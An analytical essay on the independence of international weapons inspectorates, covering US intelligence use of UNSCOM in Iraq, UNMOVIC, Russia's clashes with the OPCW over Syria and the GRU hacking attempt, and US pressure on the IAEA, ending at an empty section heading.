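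American officials confirmed the operation in January 1999, after denying that they had used any of the intelligence for their own purposes. They said the aim had always been to find weapons and that anything else was a bonus. A White House aide told TIME, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." This defence had some force, because UN resolutions called on governments to give UNSCOM information and Iraq was hiding weapons programmes from it.

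The defence does not work for a second operation, which The Washington Post reported that March. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation was unrelated to banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. Ekéus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman would not discuss whether the operation had been kept from UNSCOM, but insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

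The evidence for the second operation is weaker than for the first, because the Post relied on unnamed officials and documents it did not publish in full. But Ekéus later moved closer to Iraq's view. In 2002 he said there was "no doubt" that the Americans had wanted to influence the inspections to serve their own interests, though not in the first few years (The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*).

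### The withdrawal and the bombing

By the time these stories appeared, the inspectors had left Iraq. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Butler evacuated his staff, but they returned in November after Iraq promised full cooperation. On 15 December the IAEA reported that it had received enough cooperation to do its work, but Butler reported that Iraq had broken its promise by refusing to hand over documents and blocking some inspections. Iraq's ambassador complained that Butler had based this conclusion on five incidents in 300 inspections.

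The United States and Britain had ordered an attack two days earlier, to begin on 16 December, because they expected Butler's report to be negative, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials knew in advance what language Butler would use. They admitted trying to influence it "at the margins", according to a Washington Post story that Dixon quoted in the newspaper Green Left. Butler insisted that the report "danced to no one's tune". His account of Iraqi obstruction may well have been accurate, but these contacts gave governments that already distrusted him a good reason to doubt it.

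Butler withdrew the inspectors on the night of 15 December. He told reporters that they could not do their work properly. But according to the United Nations (1998), an American diplomat had telephoned Annan overnight to say that Butler had been advised to withdraw them. The bombing, known as Operation Desert Fox, began the next day and lasted four days. It hit several organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating and the home of the official who ran Iraq's concealment effort. It is unclear whether the intercepts helped choose the targets. American officials conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details of possible targets, but said they had helped only moderately.

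Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and the spying reports three weeks later made UNSCOM's position worse. The Post reported that Annan had "convincing evidence" of the eavesdropping, and his spokesman replied that he had "no evidence of any kind" (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Annan had no authority over UNSCOM's operations, so he could not easily investigate. Russia renewed its demand for a new chairman. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term, and left at the end of June. Nobody replaced him, and Duelfer ran UNSCOM until the Council abolished it in December 1999.

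Ekéus blamed UNSCOM's destruction on divisions in the Security Council rather than on the spying. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes an interview in which he called those divisions "the single, dominant and only reason" for UNSCOM's failure. Russia, France and China wanted to relax sanctions, and the United States and Britain did not. Washington had also weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said in 1997 that sanctions should stay even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, which contradicted the bargain in Resolution 687.

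The order of events supports Ekéus, since both the division and Iraq's ban on inspections came before the newspaper reports. But the Council replaced UNSCOM entirely when it could have kept it and appointed a new chairman, and the Iraq Inquiry found that this decision reflected the allegations of bias and spying. UNSCOM's closeness to the United States probably did not start the crisis, but it made the organisation much harder to save.

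### A more independent successor

Resolution 1284 created UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999, with Russia, France and China abstaining. In March of that year, a panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* and the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* (2003) describe the new rules.

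| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees, recruited directly |
| Money | Frozen Iraqi assets and gifts, then Iraqi oil revenue from December 1996 | A small share of Iraqi oil revenue |
| Intelligence | Joint operations with governments, which kept some of the results | Governments could supply information but could expect none in return |
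| Outside advisers | 20 commissioners, meeting about twice a year | 16 commissioners, whom the chairman had to consult on written reports |

Because Iraqi oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, no government could pressure it by withholding dues, as the United States reportedly threatened to do at the OPCW. But this arrangement was possible only because Iraq had lost a war and the UN controlled its oil sales. A great power would be very unlikely to agree to pay for its own inspection in this way.

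The intelligence rule was meant to stop governments from using UNMOVIC to collect information for themselves. Even with the rule, UNMOVIC still depended on what governments chose to tell it, and on American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft for aerial photographs.

Political pressure also affected the choice of UNMOVIC's head. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia opposed Ekéus, arguing that Iraq would not accept him and that his UNSCOM past made him a poor candidate. The job went to another Swede, Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997. Ekéus thought UNMOVIC lacked UNSCOM's competence and experience.

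UNMOVIC's greater independence did not persuade Iraq to admit inspectors. Iraq rejected Resolution 1284, and UNMOVIC spent more than two years preparing for inspections it could not carry out. Iraq let the inspectors in only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

### Inspections before the invasion

Inspections began on 27 November 2002 and continued until 17 March 2003. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections, more than six a day, at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. These figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Inspectors had little trouble getting into sites, but they held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested with Iraqi scientists.

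The inspectors found few banned items. The most important were Al Samoud 2 missiles, which Iraq had declared but which flew farther than the Council allowed. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 of them. It also found 231 illegal missile engines, 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, and a litre or less of a chemical used to make mustard agent. It looked for the mobile biological weapons plants that intelligence reports described and found none. The IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

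But UNMOVIC could not account for all the weapons Iraq had once possessed. Iraq said it had destroyed them in 1991 but had too few records to prove it. At one site, where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs, excavations accounted for 128. Blix told the Council that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" merely because it was unaccounted for (United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003)). He also refused to conclude that the missing weapons did not exist.

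This left room for opposite readings of his last report. The UN headed its press release "UN inspectors found no evidence of prohibited weapons programmes", while an American government news service ran the headline *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita 2003). Each headline fairly described part of the report.

Blix was under pressure from Washington well before the inspections started. The Washington Post reported in April 2002 that Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, had asked the CIA to look into Blix's record at the IAEA. In his memoir, *Disarming Iraq*, Blix recalled Vice President Dick Cheney telling him at a meeting that October that the United States was ready to discredit the inspections if they did not produce results. Blix kept his job until he retired at the end of June 2003. Unlike in Bustani's case, Washington did not need to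 remove him, because it could go to war without his agreement.

Ekéus and Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had proposed instead that a multinational force with UN backing make sure inspectors could finish their work. Ekéus took the plan to the White House in early February 2003, but the Bush administration did not adopt it. Annan ordered all UN staff out of Iraq, and the inspectors left on 18 March, a day before the war began. They had not yet interviewed scientists who Iraq said had helped destroy its anthrax.

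### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies set up their own teams to look for weapons and did not ask UNMOVIC for help. Blix complained that he knew their findings only from the media. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, later led the main team, the Iraq Survey Group. Its October 2004 report concluded that Iraq had no illicit weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme to produce them. It also found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, much as Iraq had told the inspectors, and that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons capability after sanctions ended.

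UNMOVIC's findings had been consistent with the Survey Group's conclusions but had not established them. The Survey Group could question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam, and it had more than a year to search an occupied country. Ekéus came closest to its conclusions before the war. In 2000 he said that Iraq had no large quantities of weapons and wanted to keep the ability to restart production quickly.

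UNSCOM and UNMOVIC were both broadly right about Iraq's weapons, but both lost their ability to inspect. UNSCOM's dependence on one power gave other governments grounds to distrust it. UNMOVIC avoided that problem, and Russia's attitude shows how much the new rules helped. In January 1999 Russia's UN ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, called for Butler's replacement. In June 2003, as president of the Security Council, he thanked Blix for his service. But the new rules could not stop the United States from acting before the inspectors had finished. UNMOVIC's remaining staff waited in New York, ready to return to Iraq, until the Council closed the organisation in 2007.

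## The chemical weapons inspectorate and Russia since 2017

Eight years after it closed UNMOVIC, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, ended it with vetoes in November 2017. Seven months later the OPCW's members gave the same task to their own secretariat, where Russia has no veto. Russia has failed to stop this work. But the OPCW has had little effect on Russia itself, even after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on British soil.

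### The end of the Joint Investigative Mechanism

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. It gave up the weapons it declared, but reports of chemical attacks continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no authority to name the attacker. In August 2015, the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible, with the support of both Russia and the United States (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

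The JIM found the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group responsible for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh. In its last report, on 26 October 2017, it also held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) lists these findings.

The JIM's weakness was that the Council had to keep renewing its mandate. Uruguay's ambassador recalled that a late renewal in 2016 had put the JIM out of action for about six months, and that many of its experienced staff had left. On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, the Council voted on extending the mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the extension and Bolivia also voted against it. The debate appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew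 Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the Council should read the report, discuss it and only then decide on renewal. The mandate had more than three weeks left, so the request was not unreasonable. Like Russia, Egypt criticised the JIM's methods, though it voted for renewal. It wanted the investigators to improve their methods and visit the sites of attacks.

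Russia's behaviour after the report came out makes its argument about timing hard to accept. It rejected the findings and on 16 November vetoed another one-year renewal. A rival draft that Russia supported got four votes, with seven against, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow time for a compromise. Twelve of the 15 members voted for it, according to the Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017), but Russia vetoed it too. The JIM's mandate expired the same day.

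### Attribution by majority vote

The Fact-Finding Mission continued to confirm chemical attacks, but nobody had the authority to determine who was responsible. In June 2018 it concluded that attackers had very likely used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah the previous year. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, called the lack of attribution a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

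Eleven countries, including the United States, Britain and France, called a special session of the OPCW's conference. Britain proposed that the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and Russia could not veto it.

Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none got more than 23 votes. On 27 June the conference adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). Russia, China, Iran, Syria, India and South Africa were among the 24 that voted against it.

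Another 26 members abstained, according to SIPRI. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 82. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 and failed. The rule that excludes abstentions had also made it easier for the United States to remove Bustani in 2002. It favours whichever side can get more governments to vote, which this time was the side that wanted to give the secretariat more power.

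Russia argued that attribution is part of the power to take coercive measures against states, which belongs to the Security Council alone. This objection is weak because the secretariat can only report what it finds, and the Council still decides whether to impose sanctions. Iran made the better point that the treaty nowhere gives the director-general or the secretariat the task of assigning responsibility. Some opponents said the members would have to amend the treaty first.

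Supporters relied on more general clauses, which allow the conference to decide any question within the treaty's scope and require it to review compliance. The secretariat must also tell the Executive Council about doubts over compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. No court has ruled on who was right. Russia's foreign ministry also blamed the result on "direct bribery of a number of delegations" and "blatant blackmail" (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*). Washington had faced similar allegations of buying votes in 2002.

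The decision gave the secretariat a standing task only in Syria. After an attack in another country, the director-general can help identify the attackers only if that country asks.

The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Syria refused to let the team in, as SABC News reported, so the team had to investigate from outside the country. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. A year later it blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the elite Tiger Forces, had carried out the best-known attack, at Douma in April 2018. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's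 ruling proves them* (2026) quotes this finding. In 2024 the team blamed the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015.

### Votes on the budget

Russia and Iran next opposed the funding for attribution. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a 2019 budget that included it, but the budget got 27 votes, one too few to pass. The conference passed it the following month. This was the first time the OPCW had voted on a budget, according to the Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*.

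| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference | Attribution for Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| October 2018 | Council | Budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Conference | Russian and Chinese plan for a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out attribution | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Conference | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
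| November 2018 | Conference | Special fund for computer systems to support attribution | 94 | 26 | 23 | Passed |
| 2021 | Conference | Budget for 2022–2023 | 102 | 12 | 18 | Passed |

The 2021 figures come from The Trench's *OPCW*, and the others come from the OPCW's record and SIPRI. Opposition to the budget fell by more than half in three years. In November 2025, members agreed on the budget for 2026 and 2027 by consensus, for the first time since 2018 (Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, 2025).

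By then the United States was the one asking for restraint, and its *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council* supported a budget with no increase in cash terms. Fernando Arias, who succeeded Üzümcü in July 2018, had said in 2021 that after a decade of inflation the OPCW could no longer maintain its programmes on such budgets. The agreed budget still pays for a return to 241 industry inspections in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*. The dispute over attribution therefore did not stop the OPCW's ordinary work, although that work had shrunk for a time.

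### The attempt to hack the OPCW

In April 2018, before the vote on attribution, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, tried to hack into the OPCW's computer network. The Dutch defence ministry published its evidence that October, and ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reprints its account. The GRU officers flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it outside the Marriott hotel, next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. They had equipment for hacking wifi networks in the boot and an antenna hidden under a jacket on the rear shelf. Dutch officers stopped them on 13 April, while the equipment was running, and escorted them out of the country.

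At the time, the OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury in March. It was also about to investigate Douma. The four men planned to travel on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analyses samples for the OPCW, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*. Britain also accused the GRU of attacking the OPCW's computers remotely in April and of emailing its staff in May while posing as the Swiss authorities.

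Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, called the trip "routine". His ministry said that the equipment was for testing the Russian embassy's defences against hackers, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia dismisses suspected spy hacking as routine trip to The Hague* (2018). That explanation does not account for why the men had switched it on beside the OPCW. The Dutch photographs and the seized equipment make the accusation against the GRU much more convincing than Russia's denial.

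Arias told the Executive Council that the secretariat had found no sign that anyone had obtained its information. But the OPCW had depended on Dutch and British intelligence to stop the operation. A weaker host country, or one friendlier to Russia, might not have noticed the car or might have chosen not to intervene.

Russia could also use information it received as a member. On 14 April, the day after the Dutch stopped the GRU team, Lavrov read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury samples. The laboratory had detected BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and he suggested that this had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW, which had already confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, explained convincingly that the BZ was in a control sample it had added to check the laboratory's work. But the explanation came several days later, which gave Lavrov time to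 spread doubt.

### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killed dozens of people on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before the OPCW's inspectors had reached the town. Russia and the three Western governments therefore had a strong interest in what the inspectors found, because the bombing had no justification unless there had been a chemical attack, for which Russia's ally, the Syrian government, would be the obvious suspect.

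The Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Two men who had worked on the case disagreed. One of them, an engineer named Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. The rebels had no aircraft, so cylinders dropped from the air would have pointed to the Syrian government. Henderson concluded that someone had more likely placed them by hand, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. In May 2019, his paper appeared on the website of a British group sceptical of the attacks.

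Brendan Whelan had written most of the first draft of the mission's interim report. It ran to more than 100 pages, and the OPCW published only 34 in July 2018. He later accused the organisation of manipulating the evidence to fit a conclusion it had already reached. Internal documents published by WikiLeaks suggested that other inspectors also had objections. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020), which takes the dissenters' side, reports complaints that senior officials had excluded inspectors from the work that followed the visit and ignored their findings.

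In January 2020 Russia organised an informal meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video. According to a United Nations summary (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He rejected the label of whistleblower, praised the OPCW's staff and asked for science and engineering to settle the question. Many of his supporters asked for more than this, and some treated his paper as proof of a hoax, although he had written only about probabilities.

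The OPCW's main answer was that neither man had seen most of the evidence. In late 2018 the mission consulted three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. It did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, after Whelan had left and Henderson had stopped helping. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) adds that Whelan never left the command post in Damascus, because he had not finished his field training, and that he agreed in writing to the interim report.

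Arias also said that Henderson's paper pointed towards attribution and so fell outside the mission's remit. This argument is less persuasive, because the path of the cylinders helped show whether an attack took place as well as who was behind it, and the mission had hired its own experts to study the cylinders. The OPCW had a better reason to prefer its experts' work, since they had more evidence than Henderson. But its confidentiality rules kept the experts' names secret, which made it harder for outsiders to compare the two analyses.

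The OPCW's inquiry looked into possible breaches of confidentiality and did not re-examine what happened in Douma. Outside investigators, supervised by Arias's deputy, interviewed 29 people. They found that Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing highly classified material after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders. They also found that Whelan had discussed secret evidence with staff who had no need to know it. The investigators called these breaches "deliberate and premeditated". Both men had refused to cooperate, and the investigators had too little evidence to say that either had sent Henderson's paper to the website.

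Whelan challenged his treatment before the ILO tribunal, which had earlier ruled for Bustani. The judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process in censuring him and awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had asked for. Al-Bab, whose author is a longstanding critic of the dissenters, points out that the judges did not rule on Whelan's claims about Douma. When the judgment attracted attention in April 2026, his supporters nevertheless presented it as a vindication. The OPCW's mishandling of his case had given its critics a new argument six years later.

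Syria and Russia took advantage of the quarrel. In April 2019, before Henderson's paper became public, Russia sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders. A year later, Syria submitted questions about the confidentiality inquiry in the *Note Verbal* of its Permanent Mission to the OPCW (2020) and asked the OPCW to publish the answers. Journalists and experts outside the OPCW examined the leaked documents, and several concluded that the documents did not undermine the final report, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*.

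The Investigation and Identification Team's 2023 finding is the best reason to believe the original conclusion. The team had a separate mandate and several more years to gather evidence. It investigated the claim that rebels had staged the attack and found no concrete evidence for it. But the team was part of the same secretariat, so its report was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought the secretariat was biased.

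### Syria suspended and Russia voted off the Council

Most governments that voted on Syria's case continued to act on the OPCW's findings. After the team's first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind the Ltamenah attacks, and Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before. Fewer countries voted against than in June 2018 but more abstained, so Russia was losing active supporters while many countries still did not want to take sides.

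The fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 let inspectors test their long-held suspicion that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Assad's government had declared 26 sites connected with the weapons. The OPCW has since heard of more than 100 others that may have been involved, and its inspectors had visited over 20 of them by May 2026. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared chemical bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). These discoveries show that the OPCW was right to refuse to certify the declaration as complete, though they do not settle what happened in Douma. The OPCW's members restored Syria's rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

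Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, when Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won seats for Eastern Europe (Interfax's *Russia loses seat on OPCW Executive Council following vote*). It has lost every election since, with 56 votes in 2024 (Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*), 51 in 2025 (TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*) and 46 at the November 2026 conference, where it lost to Poland and Estonia (UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, 2026).

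After the 2026 vote, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council and could use this to change how the treaty works (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). He overstated the danger, because a third of the Council can block a decision but cannot pass one. Still, a Council without Russia may find it harder to get Russia's cooperation, and Russia can more easily dismiss the Council's decisions as the work of its opponents.

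The OPCW changed leaders during this conflict without a crisis like the one in 2002. Eleven candidates competed to succeed Arias, and the Council held ten informal polls before it agreed on Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland. She took office in July 2026, the first woman to hold the post (Vedomosti, *Сабрина Даллафиор стала первой женщиной на посту главы ОЗХО*, 2026).

### Ukraine and the unused challenge inspection

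Dallafior inherited accusations from both sides in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine counted more than 4,600 Russian uses of chemical weapons between February 2022 and November 2024. The OPCW had samples from the front line analysed at Ukraine's request, and in November 2024 it reported that they contained CS, a tear gas. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The report did not identify who had used the gas.

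Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) reports that Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years, and that Tarabrin hopes experts will visit Russia in 2027. He says some members oppose the visit because it could damage Ukraine's image as the innocent party. Russia evidently still values a finding from the OPCW, despite having called it political for years.

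Any member could demand a challenge inspection in Russia, and Russia could not block it alone. But no member has ever requested one anywhere.

Western governments came closest to requesting an inspection after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia under the treaty, and Russia replied with questions of its own. Fifty-five members then issued a joint statement on the poisoning, but none requested an inspection. A request would have had to name a site, which Russia could have emptied before inspectors got inside. If the inspectors had found nothing, Russia could have claimed that the OPCW had cleared it. Russia could also have demanded inspections in the accusers' countries.

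Russia has never lost its vote in the OPCW's conference, and the penalties it did face came from outside the OPCW. In October 2018 the United States charged seven GRU officers over hacking, including the operation in The Hague, and the European Union created a system of sanctions for chemical weapons use. The OPCW had confirmed which poison was used in Salisbury, but British investigators named the Russian suspects. In 2019 the OPCW's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury, to the treaty's control lists.

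## The nuclear inspectorate, the United States and Iran

The United States has twice put heavy pressure on the nuclear agency, the IAEA, and relented within months both times. In 1982 it stopped taking part in the agency's work and stopped paying its dues. In 2004 and 2005 it tried to deny the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, a third term. Inspections continued throughout both disputes. The agency has lost far more since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that its inspectors had been checking and Iran then shut the inspectors out. Iran is not a great power and could do the agency little harm through money or votes, but it could refuse access after a great power attacked the inspected sites.

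### The American suspension of 1982

The dispute of 1982 grew out of Israel's bombing of Tamuz 1, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981 because Israel suspected that Iraq would use it to make material for nuclear weapons. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes the attack as the first armed attack on a civilian nuclear plant. The United States joined in condemning the raid, and that September the agency's conference cut off technical help to Israel.

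Arab governments wanted to go further and suspend Israel's rights as a member, which takes a two-thirds majority. The conference rejected this on the morning of 24 September 1982. That afternoon Iraq asked the conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, the papers showing that delegates speak for their government, which needed only a simple majority. The vote tied at 40 to 40, so the conference's president declared the proposal lost. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The agency's chief lawyer advised that his vote should count, and the president accepted it. The United States appealed and lost by 40 votes to 37. The conference then rejected the credentials by 41 votes to 39, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), and the British and American delegations walked out.

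The vote had almost no practical effect. It applied only to that year's conference, which closed about an hour later, and Israel remained a full member. But both houses of the US Congress had already called for a boycott of any UN body that rejected Israel's credentials. A member of the American mission later told Fischer that the delegation's original instructions did not include a walkout, and that Washington changed them within hours after Israeli delegates complained.

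The late change weakened the threat. Roger Kirk, then the US ambassador to the agency, recalls in the IAEA's *Personal Reflections* that the United States did not announce how strongly it would react until about two hours before the vote. He thought even another hour or two would probably have won over the one or two delegations it needed.

The United States at first withheld $8.5 million. Hans Blix, who had become head of the agency the year before, said this would not affect its work immediately, but that American absence from key meetings could cause serious problems. Iran offered to make up the loss. Blix noted that Iran's share of the budget was about 0.6 percent and that Iran had not paid it since 1980, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US pullout will not bring UN agency to a standstill* (1982).

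By February 1983 the American debt had reached $14.5 million. Kirk remembered that the agency was quickly using up its cash reserves, that other large contributors would advance very little money, and that the agency would have had to start severe cuts by the second quarter of the year. But the Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* reported at the time that the agency could operate until November, though with cutbacks and slower inspections if the dispute dragged on. The suspension also threatened American laboratories, which did much of the research on better safeguards and needed new funds by April to keep their teams together.

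The United States spent three months reviewing whether to return to the IAEA. A draft report to President Ronald Reagan, attached to the State Department's *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983), says the departments agreed unanimously that IAEA safeguards were critical to American security and that nothing could replace them in the near term. They recommended returning. By then, Congress had barred any payment until the Board certified that Israel could participate fully in the agency, a condition proposed by Senator Kasten of Wisconsin.

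A formal resolution would have failed, or the Board would have added criticism of Israel that Congress could not accept. Emil Keblúšek, the Board's Czechoslovak chairman, proposed an alternative. Blix would mention in his routine oral report that Israel was a fully participating member. Keblúšek would say he took it that the Board accepted the report, and would bring down his gavel unless somebody objected at once. Blix would then describe this in a letter to Washington, which Kasten agreed to treat as the certificate. At the Board's meeting in February 1983 nobody objected, and American payments resumed soon afterwards.

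Keblúšek's government did not recognise Israel and had voted to reject its credentials, but he and the Soviet ambassador helped because they wanted the United States in the agency. The United States wanted to return because it needed the inspections, so finding acceptable wording was enough to end the dispute. This was only a mild test of the agency's independence, because Washington was objecting to a vote by other governments, not to a finding by inspectors.

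### The campaign against ElBaradei

ElBaradei's findings angered Washington. He was an Egyptian lawyer who had succeeded Blix in December 1997. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, he told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were "not authentic". He also thought it unlikely that Iraq had wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The American government had used both claims in its case for war. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, but the Iraq Survey Group's report of October 2004 supported his findings.

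By then ElBaradei and the Bush administration were also arguing about Iran, which had hidden enrichment work from the agency for years. The administration wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei preferred to keep investigating while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran.

In December 2004 Dafna Linzer reported in The Washington Post that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material that might help remove him. Officials who had read the intercepts told her that they contained no evidence of misconduct, although some in the administration thought they showed him helping Iran out of a diplomatic difficulty. The officials were anonymous and nobody has published the transcripts. The agency's spokesman said that staff had always assumed this kind of thing went on. If they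 were right, the agency's head could not honestly promise an inspected state that its conversations with him were private.

The United States publicly objected that nobody should lead an international organisation for more than two terms. This argument was awkward because Sigvard Eklund had led the agency for five terms and Blix for four, and the Swedish government had put Blix's name forward after the United States approached it.

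The voting rules gave the United States a much easier task than in 2002. Removing Bustani had taken two-thirds of the votes cast, but the Board traditionally chooses a head by a two-thirds majority, so 12 of its 35 members could have stopped ElBaradei if all had voted. The Soviet Union and its allies used this rule in 1981 to block both leading candidates, as Fischer recounts. But Washington could not find 12 members to oppose ElBaradei. It had hoped that Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, would stand, but he declined, and nobody else had come forward when nominations closed at the end of 2004.

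On 9 June 2005 ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, in Washington, and the administration dropped its opposition. The Board reappointed him by consensus four days later. In October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

John Bolton had pushed for the removal of both Bustani and ElBaradei, and the outcomes probably differed because of what America's allies wanted. Britain and Germany had voted against Bustani, whose management also had critics outside Washington. In 2005 the European governments needed the agency's reports for their talks with Iran, and a fight over its leadership would have put those talks at risk. ElBaradei had also just been right about Iraq's weapons, which made it hard for the administration to argue that he was too trusting about Iran's.

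Money also mattered less. Washington made no public threat to withhold its dues in 2005, and such a threat would have been odd because the United States wanted more inspection in Iran. Bustani's tribunal judgment did not directly protect ElBaradei, because it did not cover reappointment.

ElBaradei did not become more cautious in his third term. In a 2007 BBC interview, he warned against giving arguments to "new crazies" who wanted to bomb Iran.

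### Iran before the strikes

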